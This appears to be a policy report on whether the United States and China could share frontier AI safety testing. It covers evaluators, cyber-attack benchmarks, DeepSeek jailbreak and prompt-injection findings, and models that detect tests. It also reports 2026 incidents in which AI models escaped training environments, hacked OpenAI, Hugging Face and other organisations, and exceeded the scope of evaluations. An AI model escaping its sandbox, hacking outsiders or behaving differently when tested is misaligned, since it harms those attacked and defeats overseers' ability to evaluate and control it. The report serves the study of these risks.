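Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli studied three private bodies that write accounting and product standards, using over 200 interviews and surveys of more than 2,000 companies. In The Regulatory Review's *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011), they argue that governments play little part in these bodies, and that countries gain influence when their companies learn about proposals early and present a common position. By this account, Europeans usually prevail in product standards and Americans in finance.

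Under the theory, Huawei should do better when Chinese companies unite behind it. Many of them backed it in Reno, where its code was chosen for the control channel but not for the data channel, so the result gives the theory modest support at best. 3GPP also gives votes to individual companies, so a united national position matters less there than in bodies where each country has one delegation.

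Governments mattered more than Büthe and Mattli's account suggests, at least for Huawei, because American export rules limited what engineers could tell the company. Drezner's account better explains why the standards body survived, but Büthe and Mattli's is more useful for understanding who gets their way within it.

None of the four theories explains the case of the radio laboratories well. Chinese laboratories were already applying American rules, so the two countries had no difference in rules to negotiate over. The United States objected to who held the products and who could question the staff.

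### How far twelve cases can go

Seven conditions that are each either present or absent can combine in 128 ways, and twelve cases can cover at most twelve of them. A condition can also accompany every success by chance. Nine of the twelve cases reached at least a common method. Suppose four in five regulated products meet a condition that has no effect on sharing. The chance that all nine successes would meet it is 0.8⁹, or 13%. This assumes the cases are independent, but several involve the same drug regulators or the same telecom company. If the nine amount to only five independent cases, the chance is 33%.

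The selection of cases probably also under-represents failures. Each case involves an institution, a published procedure or a well-known dispute, because those leave records, while rivals who never discussed sharing a test leave very little to study. Even the three cases marked "none" come from fields where the same governments shared something else. Anyone rating the conditions knows how each case ended, so it is easy to find a gain behind a success or a military secret behind a failure.

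Many of the likely causes of convergence occurred together, as they did in China's drug reforms, and joining ICH may result from a wider commitment to reform. Dangy-Caye and colleagues found that countries involved in ICH belonged to an average of 3.4 of the five other international bodies they studied, compared with 1.4 for the rest. They also acknowledge that reliance might encourage countries to join these bodies, rather than membership encouraging reliance.

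The main limit on this comparison is the timing of the cases. Before the United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, Chinese companies were already working in 3GPP, Britain had opened the Huawei centre, the FCC had recognised Chinese laboratories and China had joined ICH. Much of what followed, including the 2023 commitment to 6G and the 2025 nuclear mission, continued existing work. The cases are therefore better evidence on whether shared testing survives a growing rivalry than on whether rivals can start it. The Soviet Union did join ICAO in 1970, during the Cold War, but that gave it recognition for individual aircraft and not for their designs.

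## Who tests frontier AI now, and what the two sides share

Most of the older arrangements were already running when relations between the United States and China worsened, but none existed for frontier AI. Both countries test their own models and each other's, often for the same dangers, but neither government accepts the other's results. In 2026 they agreed to talk about AI, and the American side expects those talks to cover testing.

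### One evaluation from start to finish

In March 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, published a study of how far AI models can get through a long cyberattack without human help. It worked like this:

1. The institute chose a risk, that a model could break into a company's network by itself and so make attacks easier for people with little skill.
2. It set a task. Its engineers built a simulated company network and divided a complete attack on it into 32 steps. They estimated that a human expert would need about 14 hours.
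3. It obtained access to seven models, all of them already released.
4. For elicitation, it let the models work as agents and varied how much text each could process in one attempt, from 10 million to 100 million tokens. (A token is a short word or part of one.)
5. It scored each attempt by the number of steps the model completed.

With a budget of 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, averaged 1.7 steps, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, averaged 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, so a tester who stopped at the smaller budget would have badly underestimated some models. The best single attempt completed 22 of the attack's 32 steps, but these represented only about 6 of the 14 hours because the later steps are harder.

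The study had no threshold and led to no decision. A full evaluation needs both, and at present developers mostly supply them in safety policies they write themselves.

A month later the institute ran the same attack with Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model, which completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. The simulated network also had no defenders. Anthropic had already decided to give the model only to selected organisations, so the government's test didn't determine the release.

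### The American testers

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, has more expertise in testing frontier models than any other civilian body in the US government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate their advanced models, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The agreements are voluntary. CAISI can make recommendations, but it can't license a model or delay its release.

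Other parts of the government test models too. Since April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons, has worked with the national laboratories to check whether Anthropic's models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. The tests take place in a Top Secret environment.

A June 2026 executive order added a process for cyber risks. Security agencies, in coordination with CAISI, are to develop a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) to determine which systems count as "covered frontier models". The order encourages developers of those models to give the government up to 30 days' access before release. Giving access is also voluntary, although some in the industry fear the process could turn into licensing.

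The benchmark is classified because a published threshold could reveal what the government knows about attack and defence. That is a reasonable precaution, but China can't adopt a test it isn't allowed to see. The United States has therefore largely ruled out even a common method for cyber testing, which is the new order's main focus.

CAISI's public role has also shrunk. In June, officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its model evaluations while the government put the order into effect. Two months earlier, the White House had pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job, because he had worked for Anthropic. CAISI's troubles fit what Asia Society calls an "expertise-authority gap", in which the people who know how to test models lack power, while the agencies that have it don't have the specialists.

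The government still has some power to act. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export control law to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, on the grounds that adversaries might get around the model's safeguards.

### Britain and the European Union

The UK's institute, founded in 2023, also depends on developers' cooperation to test a model before release. It has no legal power to block a model's release. Its influence comes from technical work that other governments can reuse.

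The EU has much stronger powers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to reduce serious risks. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and access, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

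These powers apply equally to American and Chinese developers that offer models in Europe. The EU could therefore apply one set of requirements to both countries' models without either government's agreement.

### The Chinese testers

China's main legal check applies to generative AI services that could influence public opinion, and does not focus on weapons or cyberattacks. Since August 2023, a company offering such a service to the public has had to carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

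A national standard sets out the test. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions on 31 listed risks, which range from political content and discrimination to breaches of privacy. Testers draw at least 1,000 of these questions, and the model must answer at least 90% of them acceptably. It must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

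These thresholds are more precise than anything in the American system, and failing them can keep a product off the market. But while a 90% pass rate suits offensive or illegal content, where one more bad answer does limited harm, it would make little sense for instructions on making a biological weapon.

The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which Chinese standards bodies published in September 2025 under the CAC's guidance, comes closer to the concerns of Western evaluators. It covers models that escape human control and people who misuse AI to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The framework is advisory and doesn't set a test score at which a laboratory should consider a model too dangerous.

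Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, went further in July 2025, when it and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, proposed sorting models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers can release a green model normally, but a yellow one needs stronger safeguards and a more controlled release. If a model is red, they should suspend its deployment or even its development.

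The laboratory then tested Chinese and American models for seven kinds of risk, including cyberattacks, deception and self-replication. It found none of them in the red zone, but on biology and chemistry it could not rule out that most of the models belonged in the yellow zone. These results are well over a year old, so they are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Unlike the British cyber study, the tests had a published threshold, though no law obliges a developer to act on that threshold.

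CnAISDA has represented Chinese AI safety institutions abroad since February 2025. It does no testing itself, although its name resembles those of the foreign institutes. Members such as Shanghai AI Laboratory do the testing instead. Asia Society concludes that China still has no frontier AI evaluator with clear authority.

| Tester | How it gets models | Can it keep one off the market? |
|---|---|---|
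| CAISI | Voluntary agreements; downloads of open models | No |
| US security agencies, under the June 2026 order | Voluntary early access | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary agreements; public access | No |
| European Commission | Legal power to demand access | Yes, in the EU |
| CAC | Registration by the company | Yes, in China |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Downloads and public access | No |

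The United States and China therefore have no obvious pair of counterparts. CAISI's technical work resembles that of Shanghai AI Laboratory, but CAISI is a government office and the laboratory is a research institute. The CAC has the authority that CAISI lacks, but mostly uses it to control content.

### Joint tests without China

In November 2024, nine countries and the EU set up a network of AI safety institutes. The network includes the United States and Britain but not China. In December 2025, its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They have run three joint tests to find out whether they would get comparable results.

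The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint test in 2024. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, on its abilities in several languages, and on whether it invented facts that weren't in a text it had been given. Small differences in method affected the scores, as did techniques for running a model with fewer computing resources.

For the second, Singapore led participants from nine members in testing two open models in ten languages, including Mandarin, Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts and looked at five subjects:

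- privacy
- violent crime
- non-violent crime
- intellectual property
- *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals

Both people and an AI model graded the answers. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The AI grader's reliability also varied, so scores in Telugu and English might differ partly because the grader was more reliable in one language. The United States was not among the participants that signed the report.

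The third test, in 2025, moved on to agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on cybersecurity. The participants focused on problems with the method more than on the scores.

These exercises are an early stage of a shared method. They resemble ICH's working groups before they draft a guideline, because the members are still discovering which details they need to settle. Even friendly governments have not promised to accept data or verdicts from each other's institutes. China is absent from the network, so its laboratories don't take part in these discussions, although the network has already tested models in Chinese.

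### What the United States and China have in common

American and Chinese testers share more than their governments have agreed to share. In 2024 the British institute released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. The program gives a model a task, lets it use tools, records what it does and scores the result. Chinese researchers have used it. Testers everywhere also use the same public benchmarks, which anyone can download.

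The lists of risks also overlap. The EU's code of practice for frontier developers names four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. China's framework and Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests cover largely the same risks.

This falls short of a common method as drug regulators use the term. ICH members agree on a text and commit to applying it, whereas a laboratory that downloads Inspect can change the task, the budget and the scoring as it likes. Two laboratories can therefore both report on "cyber risk" after measuring quite different things. Still, the overlap shows that Chinese and Western specialists already understand each other's work, which would make it easier to write common requirements if their governments wanted them.

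### Testing each other's models

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published its evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It compared them with four American models, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks. DeepSeek releases its models' *weights*, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so CAISI could run copies on its own computers without DeepSeek's permission or cooperation. British evaluators, by contrast, needed Huawei's cooperation to see its source code.

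The American models did better on almost every benchmark, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity. CAISI also reported three weaknesses in DeepSeek's models:

- With a common jailbreak, one of them complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models.
- Agents built on the same model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions hidden in their work. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.
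- The models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American ones.

The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the report to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. His department also promotes American AI exports, so Chinese readers had a reason to doubt its neutrality. Asia Society notes that CAISI's link to "sometimes politicized" assessments of Chinese companies makes it an awkward diplomatic partner, even though any serious talks on testing would need its staff.

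DeepSeek had published its own account about two weeks earlier, in a *Nature* paper on its R1 model. The company rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, comparable to that of a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and said the model was much safer with a separate DeepSeek risk control system switched on. It also admitted that a jailbroken R1 could give workable plans for making explosives.

The two accounts contradict each other less than they seem to. DeepSeek compared its model with an older American one, and CAISI compared it with newer ones. CAISI also tested the weights alone, without the filters DeepSeek adds to its own service. This was fair, because anyone who downloads the model can leave the filters out, but it doesn't measure how safe DeepSeek's app is. If the two sides had agreed beforehand on the model version, the filters and the comparison models, they would have had much less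 to argue about.

The two sides would have more trouble with the political questions. China's registration test penalises answers that go against official values, while CAISI's test penalised answers that repeated the official Chinese line, so on some subjects a model can't pass both.

The two sides also have unequal access to each other's models. American testers can download the leading Chinese models, but the strongest American models are closed, so Chinese testers can at best query them through a commercial service. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* says the two governments need to settle issues including China's access to American models.

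Each side therefore produces data on the other's products, but neither has agreed to accept the other's data. On the three levels of convergence, the United States and China share parts of a common method but have reached no higher level.

### The government talks

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings calls the meeting a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society is more critical of the American team and says the channel did not survive the change of president mainly because neither side had involved institutions able to test frontier models. Later in 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

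AI returned to the agenda when Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. During the summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would set up a protocol of best practices to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). China then announced a new AI dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but Washington at first issued no matching statement.

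Preparations became more concrete in September. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) described plans for the first official talks solely on AI since Trump returned to office. On 20 September, after meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, Bessent said that the United States had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Chinese state media said only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI" (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*).

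Xi's state visit to Washington that week produced an agreement. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) gives the American version and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) the Chinese one. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both governments' texts:

| | American statements | Chinese statements |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
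| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel for reporting incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Testing models before release | Not in the September text; Bessent expected it in November | Not mentioned |

("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.)

The last row comes from a speech Bessent gave in New York on 10 November. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said in his prepared remarks that he expected the two sides to share what they had learned about testing advanced models before developers release them. Shi and Liu's Xinhua article on the same speech, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (2026), mentioned the dialogue but not the testing. The article was short and left out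 much else, so the omission is only weak evidence that Beijing objects. Pre-release testing is an American expectation, and neither government's September text commits anyone to it.

China's aims are less clear. On 28 September a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry whether the new arrangement reflected American ideas more than Chinese ones. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI and was also willing to keep talking to the United States, according to the Russian news agency Sputnik. Researchers at Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, complain that China has no clear public agenda, so the Americans have shaped many of the proposed topics.

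The incident channel also has gaps. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of 17 November, neither government had said who would staff it, which incidents would count or what should happen after an alert. Like a safety test, an alert needs a threshold. Without one, a government could keep quiet about a serious incident and still claim to have followed the agreement.

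Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). On the same day, Trump spoke against global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Three days earlier, the United States had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China.

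It's unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, and either government could count that as the exchange. But neither had announced a date for a separate session by 17 November, and a week later an opinion article in Caixin still described the next dialogue as scheduled for that month. As of early December, there is no public sign that testing experts from the two countries have met under the new arrangement. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

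## Whether frontier AI evaluation meets those conditions

Of the seven conditions that might explain convergence in older fields, frontier AI fully meets only the right to refuse.

| Condition | Does frontier AI meet it? | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | Barely | A large buyer or market that rewards a pass |
| Repeatable | Partly | Agreed budgets, tools and grading |
| Checkable | For released Chinese models, but hardly for American ones | Supervised access to closed models |
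| Regulators | Not yet | A body on each side that can both test and decide |
| Separable | Not for cyberattacks, but more so for loss of control | Starting with the less sensitive risks |
| Accident | Partly | An agreed account of at least one incident |
| Refusal | Yes | Nothing |

### What a developer would gain

A Chinese drug company that satisfies the FDA can sell to American patients, but a Chinese AI developer would gain very little by passing an American safety test, because most American customers can already use its models. Microsoft offers DeepSeek's R1 on its Azure cloud service, and in October 2026 Amazon's cloud business announced that it was offering GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, according to People's Daily's *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). The article, from Chinese state media, lists DeepSeek's V4 Pro at $3.96 per million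 output tokens, against $20 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. At that price, many customers will buy the Chinese model even if it has no safety certificate.

The US government is the main exception. In October the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, and other companies' products built on them, from their systems. Private companies and individuals can still use these products, according to the Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). A better safety score would probably not get the order lifted, because the government's stated reasons include the supply chain and data security.

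American developers have little to gain in China either. A public service there would have to pass the registration test, which includes questions on political content, and even then it might not attract customers. *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (The News International, 2026) reported that Alibaba barred its staff from using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, from 10 July 2026. The US government can also block access, as it did when it barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5. Developers in both countries would gain more from a result that counted in the EU, where the Commission can restrict a model.

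### Would two laboratories get the same result?

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute measured how much a model's score depends on the number of tokens and attempts the tester allows. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, they gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more tokens than usual and let them submit answers repeatedly.

| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Larger budget | Average gain |
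|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the two large gains varied widely between models. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25.2 points when the program gave the model feedback on whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 points when it didn't.

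The cyber results are the most worrying. On 71 short hacking challenges, all ten models the institute tested were still improving when they reached the 50-million-token limit. Two governments that set different token limits would report different levels of danger for the same model, and neither would have measured its full capability.

The *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its instructions and connects it to tools, also changes the score. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 11 of 15 simulated customer-service tasks with one scaffold and 8 with another. But when the researchers repeated the first run unchanged, the model completed 13, so chance could explain much of the difference.

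Running more tasks would reduce the role of chance. Suppose a model succeeds on 73% of tasks and two laboratories each run *n* of them. The difference between their scores has a standard error of at most about √(2 × 0.73 × 0.27 / *n*). Each laboratory would need up to about 600 tasks to keep the scores within five percentage points of each other 95% of the time.

A larger test wouldn't remove the effect of the scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similarly different scaffolds rank the same models, on a scale where 1 means full agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on one benchmark and 0.15 on another, though the lower figure is very uncertain, with an interval from almost 0 to 0.58.

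Evaluators then have to grade the answers. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), an AI model graded the same answers twice with the same instructions. The total score changed by about one point, but the outcome changed for 21.2% of the prompts. An average can therefore look reliable when the individual grades aren't, which matters when a single answer could be dangerous, such as instructions for making a pathogen. In their second joint test, the safety institutes found that AI graders can also be less reliable in some languages than in others.

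A model's successes are easier to share as evidence than its failures. If a model completes an attack, another laboratory can confirm each step from the log. A failure is weaker evidence, because the testers may not have drawn out the model's full ability. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) notes that METR, an American evaluation organisation, treats its own published figures as reasonable lower bounds. A government could therefore accept a rival's evidence that a model is dangerous well before it accepted evidence that a model is safe.

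### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a drug, an AI model can often detect that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to classify them. Its main measure is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each closed family did best.

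This measurement is hard to repeat. Using one fixed set of questions for every model lowered some scores by up to 0.08, more than half the gap between the best and worst models. Li and colleagues also asked the models directly, so the scores don't show how often a model thinks about tests unprompted. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites researchers who examined the internals of a Claude model and found signs that it thought it was being tested in about 26% of problems on a software benchmark and in under 1% of real conversations.

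It's less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that controlled simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which its written reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the other hazardous episodes. The two groups may have differed in other ways, and the researchers found that suspicion had no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode the model reasoned that the correct answer in a test might be to refuse, but then carried out the hazardous instruction.

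The mere possibility that a model behaves differently when tested can stop an evaluation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue a verdict on a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the test. The paper also describes a partial remedy, which requires access to the model's internals. Researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved as it did with real users.

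### Checking for oneself

Anyone who downloads a model's weights has that access. Downloading also avoids the trouble British engineers had proving that the Huawei code they read was the code in use. Two laboratories can confirm that they have the same model by comparing short digital fingerprints computed from their files. A match doesn't show what the company runs on its own servers, and weights are much harder to interpret than source code. But a laboratory in a third country can use the weights to check an American claim about a Chinese model without asking either government.

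The arrangement depends on Chinese policy. In mid-2026 China's Commerce Ministry held a month of meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai) about limiting foreign access to their best models, including unreleased ones. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported that concern about American models such as Mythos had strengthened the wish to protect Chinese ones.

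The export controls China proposed in October are milder than a ban. They cover 23 AI technologies but exempt access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, have registered to release models openly and license them abroad. If Beijing later stopped open releases, American testers could only query new Chinese models from outside, as Chinese testers do with the leading American ones.

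Chinese researchers have argued that a meaningful safety assessment requires access to the system. Asia Society warns that Washington can easily read this argument as pressure to hand over sensitive technology. The closest equivalent to the Huawei centre would be supervised access, in which visitors run tests on the developer's premises and leave without a copy of the system. No American developer is publicly known to have offered this to a Chinese tester.

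### Who can test and who can decide

Neither country has a frontier AI regulator comparable to the FDA, since CAISI can't block a model and the CAC concentrates on content. Asia Society adds that Chinese testers don't seem to work as closely with developers as CAISI does. They also appear to lack the links to security agencies that would let them test under classified conditions.

Companies largely settle the matter themselves, as Bach and Newman's theory predicts when neither market has a capable regulator. Microsoft and Amazon, for example, decide which Chinese models to offer their customers.

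Choosing partners for an exchange would also be awkward. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of the Chinese institutions that can evaluate models, has been on the Entity List since 2025. The 2022 exemption that helped American engineers work with Huawei on standards might cover joint work on a published AI standard, but probably not a private exchange of test results. According to Asia Society, American officials, including those at CAISI, had not engaged seriously with China's AI safety specialists by mid-2026.

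### Keeping military secrets apart

A nuclear reviewer can visit a power station without entering a submarine base, but a single AI model may be able to both write a company's software and break into a power grid, using the same weights. A good test of whether a model can break into a grid is therefore sensitive in itself, like the classified American cyber benchmark.

Asia Society thinks chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse could be the easiest subject to discuss first, since neither government wants third parties to gain such abilities. It considers cyber more sensitive because of Chinese operations against American infrastructure. But biology tests would need some secrecy too, because a detailed test question about making a pathogen can reveal part of the answer.

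Loss of control is probably the easiest risk to separate from military secrets. At a Brookings event in October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, suggested technical exchanges on how to evaluate that risk and how to test models that recognise when they are being tested (China Daily, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, 2026). Governments could discuss either subject without describing their weapons.

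### Accidents both sides recognise

Several AI models exceeded the limits set for them in 2026. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* describes how a group of OpenAI models broke out of their training environment in July and hacked OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Anthropic later found that its models had compromised three other organisations in July. Google's Gemini and Kimi-K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, also went beyond the intended scope of safety evaluations.

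None of these events was on the scale of Chernobyl, but together they have involved developers in both countries. There's no public sign that the two governments agree on which of them their planned incident channel would have covered. So far, the evidence of a shared accident comes mostly from companies and journalists.

Because some of the incidents happened during tests, safer testing is an obvious subject for cooperation. Sheehan asked how to make *sandboxes*, the isolated environments where testers run models, actually constrain those models. But judging by the older fields, a shared fear may not lead either government to accept the other's test results.

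### The right to refuse

Neither government has promised to accept the other's tests, so both keep the right to refuse, though enforcing a refusal is harder. A regulator can ground an aircraft or stop a shipment of drugs, but it can't recall model weights that people have already copied. The order against DeepSeek, for example, removes the company's products from federal systems but doesn't affect copies on other computers.

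### Two problems the older tests didn't have

Models change much faster than standards. According to *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), ISO reviews its standards every five years, and IEC, its counterpart for electrical technology, reviews its own every three to twelve. Anthropic released the three Claude Opus models in the British study within nine months. At that pace, about a dozen would appear between one ISO review and the next.

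Companies update their own safety frameworks more quickly, but Ziosi and colleagues found that these frameworks use different terms and often don't give reasons for their thresholds. A standard might last longer if it specified what testers must report but not the passing score. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve of performance against computing effort instead of a single score, and testers could use such a rule for several generations of models.

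The other problem is that a test can lose its value once it is published. A drug doesn't work better because its maker has read the trial protocol, but a model may score better if the questions and answers enter its training data. A developer could also train a model to fail published questions about weapons without removing the underlying ability. Models sometimes identify a test without being told, and *The Evaluation Differential* mentions one that guessed its task came from BrowseComp, a public benchmark.

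Rivals could publish the method and each write their own secret questions. They would then need to show that the two sets were equally difficult, perhaps by running both on an older open model.

### Proposals that copy older bodies

In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that the world would eventually need something like an IAEA for the most advanced AI, with the power to inspect systems and require audits. Their proposal resembles nuclear safeguards, which depend on binding agreements and materials that inspectors can measure. No government has accepted such an agreement for AI, and people can copy model weights without anything going missing from an inventory. The IAEA's peer reviews would be easier to adapt to AI, because they need only a willing host and experts it trusts. A Chinese or American testing body could host one even before its government decides who regulates AI.

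*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, uses ICAO as one of its precedents. Under its proposal, an international organisation would certify each country's system for regulating AI, rather than companies or models. Countries could then ban imports of goods that rely on AI from uncertified places. The audits would need a competent regulator to examine, which both countries lack. The import ban could supply the gain that is missing today, but it would work better for physical goods than for a model that anyone can download.

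Standards work by safety institutes comes closest to ICH, in which officials with technical knowledge write common guidelines. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three possible groups:

| Group | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The United States and its partners | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds |
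| The United States and China, perhaps with those partners | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The existing ISO/IEC committee on AI | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting models |

The group with China fits present conditions better than an inspectorate or a certification system would, because a common incident plan doesn't require repeatable scores or access to anyone's weights. Its weak point is adoption. ICH's members can put a guideline into effect at home, whereas CAISI can only recommend one. China also had a strong commercial reason to adopt ICH's rules, and an incident plan offers no similar incentive.

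### The case for harmonizing early

Harmonization becomes harder once each country has its own laws, staff and habits. China's older drug rules stayed in force alongside ICH's guidelines for years and sometimes contradicted them. In AI, the two countries' testers still use some of the same software and worry about many of the same dangers. The persistence of China's older drug rules is another reason to start harmonizing AI evaluation while the two leaders are still meeting.

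Each country is also exposed to the other's mistakes. American companies run Chinese models, and an agent that escaped from a laboratory in Beijing could attack computers in California within minutes. If the Chinese laboratory had learned from Americans how to contain its tests better, both countries would be safer.

Cooperation does not require much trust at first. Kyle Chan of Brookings proposes "selective sharing", which could begin with limited details of incidents, including information already public. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejects arms control as a framework for now because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the necessary data. He considers standards, principles and guidelines more realistic.

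### The case against

A technique that brings out a model's dangerous ability in a test can also help somebody use that ability. If American testers explained how they get a model to complete a cyberattack, they might improve Chinese attacks, and Chinese testers would run the same risk. Even a list of what a test covers could show a rival which weaknesses the tester hasn't noticed.

A shared test could also give false assurance, as the standard heparin test did. If the United States and China both adopted an AI test that models could recognise, they might both make the same mistake, whereas two independent tests might give different results. The two governments could also disagree politically about what "safe" means. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) notes that China defines AI risks more explicitly in terms of sovereignty and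 social stability than Western governments do.

Some Americans would also fear losing their lead. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October 2026 that the top Chinese models were about 3% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores, down from 15% earlier in the year. The narrower gap could mean that there is little lead left to protect, or it could make protecting what remains more important. Benchmark scores can't settle the question, since developers may not have released their strongest models.

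These objections are strong against sharing secret questions, agreeing on thresholds or accepting a rival's certificate. They are much weaker against agreeing on how to contain a model during a test, or requiring reports to state the model version, token budget and scaffold. Such rules would reveal little about anyone's attacks, and a tester who followed them would still have to show separately that the model was safe.
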